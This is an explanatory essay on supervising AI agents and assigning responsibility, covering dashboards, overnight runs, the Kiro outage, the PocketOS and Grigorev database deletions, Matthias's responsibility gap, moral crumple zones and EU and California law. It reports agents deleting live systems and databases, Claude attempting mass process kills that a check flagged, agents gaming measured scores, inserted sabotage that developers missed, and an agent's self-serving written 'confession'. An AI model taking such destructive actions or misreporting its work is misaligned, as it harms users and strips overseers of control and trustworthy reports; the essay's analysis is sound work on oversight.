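Better displays help with some parts of supervising agents. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 coworkers who regularly ran coding agents in parallel, most often three at a time. These users missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what. The researchers then built a dashboard that shows which agent needs attention, and tested it with 16 developers on short coding tasks. With the dashboard, developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak. Neither their sense of control nor their reported success in redirecting the agents improved significantly.

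That result makes sense, because a supervisor can know which agent is waiting without knowing whether its work is right. Even a direct warning may not be enough. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

### Runs that nobody watches

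In an overnight run, a person gives the instruction in the evening and reads the result in the morning. Vorwerck describes one at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m., leaving three sets of proposed code changes for review. Nuro's agents work overnight on tasks with a measurable score, such as reducing a program's memory use, so that they can tell whether each attempt is an improvement. Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands outright in their settings.

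This design is sensible because the changes take effect only after somebody accepts them. Its weak point is the score, because an agent can get a good one by a bad method, as the one that measured a single fruit fly did. A reviewer who sees three improvements in the morning may not ask how the agent got them. Vorwerck's examples also come from satisfied customers on Anthropic's own site, so they show what is possible but not how often such runs go wrong.

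When an agent runs overnight, an automated check may be the only thing that can stop a bad command before it takes effect. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to end processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode, an automated check, flagged the commands before they ran.

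Other agents run on a schedule or in response to an event, such as an arriving email or a price change, without a person starting each run. Anthropic's February study found agents checking the health of computer systems at regular intervals, watching inboxes for urgent business messages and trading cryptocurrency, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. On the study's 10-point scales, Claude rated these groups between 7.5 and 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 to 2.2 for risk.

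The risk per action is low, and the study estimates that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. But that is one in every 125, and an event-triggered agent may take that many actions in a morning. It may also be following an instruction written months earlier for messages that looked different. Some failures also leave no visible sign. If the agent overlooks an urgent email, the operator receives no alert, just as she would if there were no urgent emails.

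People can still supervise such agents by reviewing a sample of their work. Suppose an agent answers 200 emails a day and gets one in twenty wrong, or about 70 a week. A reviewer who reads ten answers at random has a 40% chance of seeing at least one error, and if she reads fifty, the chance is 92%. If she catches only 39% of the errors she reads, the rate from the silent-defect experiment, her chance of catching at least one in fifty answers drops to 63%. Sampling therefore works reasonably well for common errors, but it would probably miss one that affects a single customer in a thousand.

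### The missing television series

In October 2026, a Swedish television production seemed to show the damage an unsupervised AI agent can do. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, and that the agent had deleted the whole series beyond recovery, along with hundreds of days' work. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" the same day but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

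TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed the "human factor". Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this did not rule out AI involvement. For instance, if an employee had approved an agent's deletion without reading it, the two accounts could both have been true. By 19 October, TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

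TV4 has confirmed that the edited series is gone, that the backup failed, and that the raw footage survives. Mastiff has to edit the series again, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027. The claim that an agent was involved comes from Aftonbladet's anonymous sources, and TV4's investigation contradicts it. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but it is the only party to have given its account on the record, and nobody has published a deletion log that would settle the matter. The case therefore shouldn't count as an agent incident. A working backup would have prevented the delay however the files were deleted.

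### Matching the arrangement to the task

The value of a supervisor depends on whether people can reverse the agent's actions, how fast the agent acts, and whether someone watching the screen could see its errors.

| Task | Can people reverse it? | Speed | Are errors visible? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a separate copy of a program that has good tests | Yes | Fast | Mostly | Unsupervised, with a review before the changes take effect |
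| Booking travel on a website | Partly | Slow | Yes, to the traveller | Supervised, with an easy way to take over |
| Writing to a customer | No | A few messages at a time | Yes, if she reads them | The agent drafts and a person sends |
| Deleting files from a live system | Only with separate backups | Hundreds a second | Too late | A technical block or delay, and one approval for the whole list |
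| Analysing data for a report | Until somebody relies on it | Any | Often not | Unsupervised, then an expert check by a different method |
| Watching an inbox for urgent messages | Not once a deadline has passed | Continuous | Wrong alerts are, missed ones aren't | Unsupervised, with regular samples of what the agent ignored |

Most jobs contain several of these tasks, so one setting for the whole run will usually be too strict for some actions and too loose for others. Some of the users Vorwerck interviewed already use different settings for different actions. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve messages to other people. For the shared folder, the agent could sort a copy overnight and present one list of proposed deletions in the morning.

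Tasks whose errors are both irreversible and invisible remain a problem with or without supervision. Suppose an agent pays 300 supplier invoices a month, and one arrives with a fraudster's bank details in place of the supplier's. An unsupervised agent pays it. A supervisor who approves every payment sees a familiar name and a plausible amount, and probably approves it too. The company would do better to have the agent hold any payment to a changed account until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number already on file.

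## Who is responsible when nobody was in control

If nobody phones the supplier and the agent pays the invoice into the fraudster's account, the company will ask who is responsible. That question could mean any of four things.

Someone causes a loss if it would not have happened without their actions. The fraudster, the agent, the employee who connected the agent to the bank account and the manager who thought a phone call unnecessary all caused this one. Someone is to blame if they deserve criticism for the loss, answerable if they owe others an explanation of it, and liable if they owe others compensation.

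The duty to explain a loss and the duty to pay for it often fall on different parties. If an AI agent sends a supplier's payment to the wrong account, a finance director who started last week may have to explain the error to the board, although her predecessor designed the process. The company may have to pay the supplier again even if none of its staff did anything wrong. The agent helped cause the loss, but it owns nothing to pay compensation with.

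Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame only if she knew the relevant facts, or could have found them out, and had enough control to act differently. Premise 5 relies on both conditions, so it is mainly a claim about blame. A user who couldn't tell which files the agent was deleting may still owe her colleagues an explanation of why she ran it on their live folder.

### The responsibility gap

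In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued in five steps that nobody can fairly take responsibility for some of what learning machines do.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator knows from the manual what it will do, so she is responsible when it works as described. If it does something else because of a flaw, the manufacturer is responsible.
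3. A machine that learns changes its own rules while it works, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for those actions.
5. Society will not give up such machines, so harms with nobody responsible for them will become more common.

A candle illustrates the second step. If its owner burns the house down while using it properly, she is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. For the third step, Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the elevator will eventually minimise average waiting times, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by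 trial and error has to make errors, so a bad result is not evidence of a defect.

An agent sorting a folder doesn't usually learn in this sense, because the model behind it stays the same during the run. But its actions still depend on everything it reads along the way, so no manual could list them beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives a broader version of Matthias's point that fits agents well: the more complex a technology is and the less people can intervene in it, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible.

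The kind of mistake an agent will make is easier to predict than the exact mistake. Although nobody could have foreseen that the agent would delete the second budget, anyone who had read about a few incidents could have foreseen that an agent with permission to delete files might delete the wrong one.

### Replies to Matthias

Because the general risk is foreseeable, a critic can blame the person for choosing to delegate. Someone who lends her car to a drunk friend is to blame for the crash even though she couldn't have predicted where it would happen. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the particular wait. The separation makes little practical difference to the folder's owner. If she let an agent work on her colleagues'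 files without a backup, they will want to criticise that decision.

The reply is less persuasive when the person had little choice or poor information about the risk. An employee whose manager requires her to use an agent has not chosen to delegate in the ordinary sense. She also should not be blamed for every kind of harm just because she accepted the risk of one kind. If she accepted a small risk that the agent would misfile documents, and it emailed the Legal folder to a client, she is to blame for the email only if she had reason to think that could happen.

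Another reply is that several people can share responsibility. Matthias looks mainly for a single operator, programmer or manufacturer to hold responsible, but what an agent does also depends on its deployer and the services it uses. Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share responsibility for oversight. Builders determine whether users can inspect and steer the agent's work, and deployers determine whether users have the time and authority to act on what they find.

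Sharing responsibility among the developer, deployer and user closes the responsibility gap if each did something slightly wrong. It helps less if each behaved reasonably. For example, the developer may have chosen a default that suits most customers, the deployer may have kept it, and the user may have checked what people normally check. None of these decisions is blameworthy, and neither is their combination. Sharing responsibility also gives each party someone else to blame.

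The strongest objection to Matthias's conclusion is that people can be answerable without being to blame. He distinguishes two meanings of responsibility, being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs and being open to reactions such as resentment or praise, but makes control a condition of both. People regularly owe explanations for things they did not control, as a hospital's director does after a death that nobody could have prevented. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) accordingly distinguish a gap in culpability, which can exist alone, from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, meaning people's sense of their own duty to prevent harm.

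Keeping full traces lets a deployer explain what happened in a run. If it can't explain a run because it kept no traces, it is to blame for that, even if nobody is to blame for the result.

Some gaps in blame are also acceptable. Matthias describes a technician remotely steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. Most people would accept that, but they would object if the cost fell on one customer who got no explanation or compensation.

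### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents after which people blamed somebody who had only limited control, whereas Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

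Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

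Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. The accident had begun with a clogged pipe that had been causing problems for weeks, while managers chose to keep the reactor running.

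Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. A person in a moral crumple zone may therefore deserve some of the blame, but Elish argues that they get too much. This makes the concept harder to apply, because someone has to judge how much blame would be fair. Elish also chose her cases to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how common it is. One of them closely resembles supervising an AI agent. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges.

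The same failure can involve both a responsibility gap, where nobody clearly deserves blame, and a moral crumple zone, where an operator gets blamed anyway. People still look for a culprit, and the nearest operator is the easiest to find.

In a supervised deployment, the log shows a person's name beside the harmful action, so the moral crumple zone is the greater danger. An unsupervised deployment has no such person, so the responsibility gap seems to fit it better. Matthias rejects having an expert check every decision, arguing that people need these machines precisely where no expert is available.

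But someone chose to let the agent run unsupervised. An engineer who starts an agent at 10 p.m. chooses its task and permissions, and she can take as long as she likes to think about them. She may well know more about the risks than an approver who has four seconds to read a command. It can therefore be easier to identify someone to blame for an unsupervised run than for a supervised one. A gap in responsibility is most plausible when the engineer took sensible precautions and something very unusual happened anyway. It is also plausible when an agent still follows an instruction written months ago by an employee who has since left.

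### The fiftieth prompt

An approver who clicks without reading is a hard case for both ideas. Suppose an employee has been approving an agent's actions all afternoon. She clicks "allow" on the fiftieth prompt without reading its plain statement that the agent will delete the live customer database.

She is to blame under the usual conditions, because the information was on her screen and the button for refusing worked. Matthias's argument does not excuse her, since she did not have to predict anything.

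Yet in Anthropic's test with planted commands, only about one tester in twenty refused a dangerous command that came this late. A deployer can't reasonably rely on a check that almost everyone fails, and the employee who happened to be on duty seems unlucky.

People can be at fault for a common failing, such as breaking the speed limit. But a driver can slow down by deciding to, whereas people can't stay attentive for hours just by deciding to. The employee could have noticed that she had stopped reading, and then taken a break or told her manager. Her blame depends on whether she noticed and whether her job allowed either response.

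If her employer set a quota, required a prompt for every action and gave her no way to change this, most of the blame belongs to the employer. An incident report that gave "operator error" as the cause would put her in a moral crumple zone. A freelancer has a much weaker defence if she set up the prompts herself, could have blocked deletions outright and knew she had been approving prompts without reading them since lunch. She is more to blame for deciding to carry on like that than for the click itself.

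Both are answerable. Whoever redesigns the arrangement needs to know what the approver saw and when she stopped reading, and only she can tell them.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control, the kind of control that would keep people responsible for what an autonomous system does. Neither condition requires anyone to watch every step. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understood what the system could do and recognised that others could fairly hold her responsible.

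The owner of the shared folder wants duplicates removed because they cause confusion, and she doesn't want to lose any information. The table shows how the conditions apply to four ways the run might go.

| Run | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works overnight, compares the contents of files and keeps any it is unsure about | Met, although nobody is watching | Met, if the owner understood the set-up when she chose it |
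| The agent compares only names, and the owner approves every deletion | Not met, because the agent ignores what the files contain | Met only if she knew how it identified duplicates |
| The agent loses the rule about the Legal subfolder during compaction | Met until the summary drops the rule | Possibly met by a developer who knew that summaries lose rules |
| The agent deletes colleagues' files because "Folder access: on" covered the whole team's work | Not met | Not met by an owner who thought it covered only her own files |

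The second row shows why approval can mean so little. The owner's name appears beside every deletion, but she did not understand what she was approving, and the agent was never responding to her reason for wanting the duplicates gone.

Applying the conditions takes judgement. The user, her employer and a customer may have conflicting reasons, and the tracking condition does not by itself settle whose count. A person may also understand an agent only partly. Chiou and Lee add in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that tracking and tracing do not fully address problems that arise in the moment, as a person and a machine interact. The tracing condition is probably most useful before a run begins, because a deployer that can't name the person who understands what the agent could do shouldn't start it.

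### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Wang and colleagues describe its task as fixing a bug. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which disrupted AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, for about 13 hours in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times made the incident public in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it.

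Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* explains that two people normally had to approve Kiro's changes. Kiro was working through an engineer with unusually broad permissions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites the newspaper's sources as saying that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineer did not need a second person's approval.

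On the newspaper's account, the two-person sign-off that Wang and colleagues say Kiro "bypassed" did not apply to that engineer's role, so the agent had no barrier to get around. If it had got around a working barrier, suspicion would fall first on its developer. The more pressing question here is who gave the role those permissions, and whether that person knew an agent would inherit them.

Amazon attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also said that no customer had asked about the interruption.

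Journalists were sceptical. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that in this case the agent made it. The Decoder observed that AWS introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems only after the outage, which suggests that user error was not the whole explanation. A senior AWS employee had told the Financial Times that engineers let the agent work without intervention and that the results were "small but entirely foreseeable".

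Amazon and the newspaper also disagreed about a second incident, which the newspaper's sources linked to another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Neither side is neutral. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies and, according to Gizmodo, wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Amazon has not published its internal review. But the two accounts of the December outage agree on most of the facts and differ mainly in which cause they emphasise.

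Amazon is right that the permissions were a cause, and probably the easiest one to fix, but that doesn't make the agent's involvement a coincidence. A person delegated a repair, and the agent chose to do it by deleting a live environment. An engineer doing the repair by hand would have had to think of that method first and might have hesitated before using it.

"User error" is the least convincing part of Amazon's explanation. If somebody misconfigured the role, the mistake is theirs, and they may not have been the engineer who was using it. "Broader than expected" implies that somebody was surprised, and if that was the engineer, the knowledge condition for blame was not met. The term "user error" directs attention to the nearest person, as in Elish's examples, although Amazon has not named anyone and the press reports mention no punishment.

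There was no responsibility gap at the company level. Amazon built the agent, deployed it, set the permissions and employed the engineer, so it is answerable whichever of these went wrong. Amazon added peer review afterwards, which shows that it had the power to prevent this accident. The change isn't an admission of guilt, since a sensible company improves its procedures after any accident.

Amazon faced a similar dispute in March 2026, after outages on its retail website. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Citing CNBC, Nolan adds that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon maintained that only one incident involved AI. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that in that incident an engineer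 had followed inaccurate advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. This time Amazon added that its own systems had let the engineers' error spread further than it should have. That is a better explanation than "user error" alone, because it includes something the company controlled.

AWS has since made it easier to separate an agent's permissions from a person's. According to *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), AWS began previewing a feature in December 2026 that gives each agent its own identity, with credentials that expire within hours. An administrator could then give an agent less access than the engineer it works for, and investigators could distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's. The administrator still decides how much access is appropriate, so a careless one could give the agent full access.

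Kiro's own team now separates the agent's role from the engineer's more clearly. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent that investigates alarms and leaves the decision to the engineer on call. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. In one case the alarm went off at 2:33 a.m., the agent finished its diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer typed a one-sentence decision. This arrangement is much safer than letting the agent delete things. But an engineer who reads a confidently worded brief at 2:45 a.m., after the agent has ruled out every other explanation, could easily be blamed if the brief is wrong.

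### Blame for the PocketOS deletion

Several companies were involved in the PocketOS database case, so more parties could be blamed. Mallett quotes the founder, Crane, as saying, "This isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API." Crane blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards.

Crane also published what he called the agent's written confession, which listed the safety rules the agent had broken. The text reads like an acceptance of blame, but a model generated it when asked for an explanation, and it left out the decisions that made the deletion possible.

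People made the decisions that allowed the data loss. Railway's API deleted data without a delay, PocketOS ran the agent on a computer that held a token with full access, and Cursor's product let the agent send a destructive request without a person's approval. A change by any one of the three companies could have prevented the loss, so responsibility looks shared rather than absent. It is harder to decide how large each share should be. Railway knew most about the danger of its own API, and PocketOS could most easily have kept the token away from the agent.

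### Whoever sets the permissions, or the user

These cases suggest placing most of the responsibility on whoever sets an agent's permissions and check-ins. That person decides when no run is in progress, and one decision protects every later run. An employer or a software company also sees many runs, so it can learn how often approvers miss things, which no single approver can. Wang and colleagues conclude that the set-up determines what users can know, stop and undo, which supports the same view.

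Who takes the blame also affects deployers' incentives. If the user takes it, a deployer can protect itself by adding another prompt, which costs almost nothing and may make the user less attentive. If the deployer takes it, a technical block becomes a better investment than another prompt. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it, and that they set clear procedures for reporting failures. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

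One reason to leave responsibility with the user is that she may be the only person who knows that the Legal files in her folder are sensitive or that the two departments have separate budgets. A company with a million customers can't find out such things. If somebody else always took the blame, she would have less reason to mention them or to check the result, and deployers might restrict their agents so much that they were hardly worth using. OpenAI's assurance to users that they are "always in control" reflects this view, but the assurance is fair only to the extent that users do have control.

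The user is often also the person who set the permissions. Nolan describes the engineer Alexey Grigorev, who was updating a website with Claude Code when the agent destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on his new laptop had led the agent to treat the real system as duplicates it could safely delete. AWS support helped him recover the data. He later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent", and that by letting it both make and carry out the changes he had removed the checks that should have stopped it.

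Grigorev's judgement of himself seems fair. He knew how such systems work, safer settings were available, and he chose not to use them. The same judgement would be harsh on a beginner who kept the default settings and didn't know her laptop was connected to a live database. Premise 5 is right about her, and about an employee approving prompts in an arrangement she can't change, but it does little to excuse somebody who understood the risk and set up the arrangement herself.

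The same test applies to the lost budget. If the company's IT department gave the agent permission to delete anything in the folder and turned off the recycle bin, IT is mainly to blame. If the owner turned off the recycle bin to save space, she is mainly to blame. If everyone took reasonable care and the file is still gone, perhaps nobody is to blame, but the department that lost its budget is still entitled to an explanation and some help reconstructing it.

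## What the law asks of supervisors, deployers and developers

The department that lost its budget may deserve an explanation, but whether it has a legal right to one depends on the country, the agent's purpose and when its developer put it on the market. As of early December 2026, California has a rule on AI and liability in force, and Singapore has published voluntary guidance on agents. The European Union's new product liability rules take effect within days. The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act, which are the most relevant to premises 2 to 4, will not apply for almost another year.

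### Which agents the AI Act covers

The AI Act reserves these duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on a system's purpose. One group consists of stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The other consists of systems built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. An agent that shortlists job applicants would probably be high-risk, but one that tidies a shared folder would not, even if it could delete many files. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database probably wouldn't be high-risk either.

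The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Legislators delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Some systems will be exempt for longer. A company that lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type of system without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The exemption is hard to apply to agents because developers often replace the model inside them. A new model may plan differently and request approval less often, and it is unclear whether that counts as a significant design change.

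A related duty already applies to providers (roughly, the developers) and deployers. From February 2025 they had to ensure their staff's "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support it, and under the amended article they need not guarantee any particular level. A deployer could probably comply by sending a supervisor on a course, without checking whether she can recognise an agent's mistakes.

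### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The table compares the abilities an overseer must have with what studies and incidents suggest about people supervising agents.

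| What Article 14 demands | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | All 12 regular users interviewed for Atlas had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias) | People told that automatic checks were basic still left 43 of 71 silent defects unfixed, usually with high confidence |
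| Interpret its output correctly | Some of the same people produced output that exposed a defect and did not recognise it |
| Decide not to use its output, or disregard, override or reverse it | Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and reversal depends on what the action left intact |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Ten of 30 products had no documented way to pause or stop, and Summer Yue's typed commands did not stop her agent |

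Most of this evidence comes from programming, and none of it from systems the Act classes as high-risk. A trained official who reviews visa applications might do better. The larger difficulty is that Article 14 governs how a system is designed, requiring providers to *enable* people to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could supply a complete trace, a warning about over-reliance and a working stop button, and the overseer might still catch few errors. Whether that counts as effective oversight will depend largely on guidelines and on the standards whose delay led to the postponement.

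The wording on stopping calls for a halt in a safe state, which is stricter than it looks. An agent that deletes each original before writing the copy does not halt safely if it is stopped between the two steps, when neither the original nor the copy exists.

Article 14 doesn't clearly rule out unsupervised runs. People must be able to oversee the system "during the period in which they are in use", which could mean every minute of an overnight run or the months for which a company uses the system. On the second reading, a deployer could review samples each morning and keep the power to switch the agent off. That would suit slow, reversible work, but it would be a poor safeguard for an agent that rejects hundreds of job applicants before the morning review.

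The rule is most specific for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation is sensible because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may adopt it. But both reviewers start from the system's match, and research cited by Mitchell and colleagues suggests that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own.

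### Deployers and their logs

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list doesn't include time for oversight, though a court might treat it as part of support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. But a company whose agent has been miscalculating applicants' scores for months won't know to suspend it or report the error until someone notices.

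IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for the original August 2026 deadline, warns that teams tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what she may decide, when she should intervene, whom she should contact and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. These records would show that the deployer had assigned someone to oversee the system, but a record of how many planted errors she caught would be better evidence that she can do so.

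The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. For remote biometric identification, they must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the match. The article gives no such list for other systems, so a log of every tool call might satisfy it without showing why an agent treated two applicants as the same person or what the approver's screen displayed.

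Deployers must keep these logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the deployer may need a contract that gives it access to the trace. Six months may also be too short for silent defects, since an error in January's figures might surface only when somebody prepares the annual accounts.

### Compensation when nobody can reconstruct the run

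The AI Act sets out duties before and during use. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) partly governs compensation afterwards. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and treats software as a product. It covers products that companies first place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a May 2026 correction changed from 9 December. Earlier products remain under the old rules.

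A person who claims under the directive must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. She doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, so someone may have to pay compensation even where a responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame.

The directive leaves out much of the harm that agents cause, however. Only private individuals can claim, and lost data counts only if it was not used for professional purposes. A family that lost its photographs to an agent could claim the resulting financial losses, and compensation for distress if national law allows it. A company in PocketOS's position could not claim under the directive. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity,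 which could include some agents.

Among other defences, developers can argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. It resembles Matthias's point that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. But a developer would struggle to use it when an agent wrongly deletes a folder, because so many people have already reported such deletions. Developers also can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose later if it came from an update they controlled.

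A court may reduce or refuse an injured person's compensation if she was herself at fault, for instance because she allowed a deletion without reading the prompt. But if somebody else clicked "allow", such as an inattentive employee, that person's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes her. The developer may be able to recover some of the money from others under national law.

A missing or unreadable trace ordinarily hurts the claimant, who has to prove her case. The directive shifts some of that risk to the defendant. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the defendant does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

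Courts can also require the evidence in an easily understandable form, if that is proportionate. The law firm CMS concludes that manufacturers will have to prepare a clear summary for the person suing them, sometimes against their own interest. A summary of an agent's trace could save her hours. But she would need the trace as well, because the developer may leave an awkward step out of the summary, just as an agent can leave one out of its closing message.

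It is unclear what counts as failing to disclose. Freshfields, another law firm, asks whether a missed deadline or an incomprehensible presentation would be enough, and expects many defendants to disclose more than they need to as a precaution. A million lines of logs may help a claimant little more than no disclosure would.

The hardest case is when a trace has been deleted before the claimant sues. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue, and generally no more than ten years from when the product came onto the market. But a deployer of a high-risk system may be free to delete its logs after six months, and the Act's logging rules don't cover deployers of an agent that isn't high-risk. A company that deleted a trace under its normal policy has nothing to hand over and could argue that it has not failed to disclose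 anything.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely. It must presume a defect if there was an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. The malfunction rule helps someone whose agent erased her whole disk much more than someone whose agent made a plausible mistake in her tax return.

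### Blaming the AI in court

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

The legislature's reasons are close to Matthias's argument. In its analysis, *AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that autonomous systems can behave in ways that developers and deployers cannot foresee. Courts might then struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blameworthiness.

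The rule solves less of that problem than it seems to, because defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent did it, but it can argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen the deletion. It can also blame the employee who approved it, as Amazon in effect did when it attributed the Kiro outage to "user error". The injured person still has to prove every other part of her claim.

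Companies have tried versions of the forbidden defence. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case in which a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. It saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

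The case is a useful comparison but a weak precedent for agents. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot also gave only information, so everyone could read its exact words. When an agent takes actions, the parties may first have to establish what it did.

### A worked example: the deleted family archive

Suppose a firm in France scans and stores family letters and photographs for private customers. In 2028 it buys a newly released agent and has it remove duplicate accounts overnight, with nobody watching. Two customers are called Anne Martin. The agent deletes one of their accounts and everything in it, and the owner finds out nine months later, after the last backup containing her files has expired. Establishing who did what would require the following records.

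| Record | Who probably holds it | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction, standing rules and any summaries that replaced them | The firm, or the developer if the agent ran on its servers | Whether the firm told the agent to match accounts by name |
| The trace, with the time of each tool call | The firm or the developer | Whether the agent compared the accounts' contents first |
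| The database's own deletion log | The firm or its hosting company | Which login deleted the account, and when |
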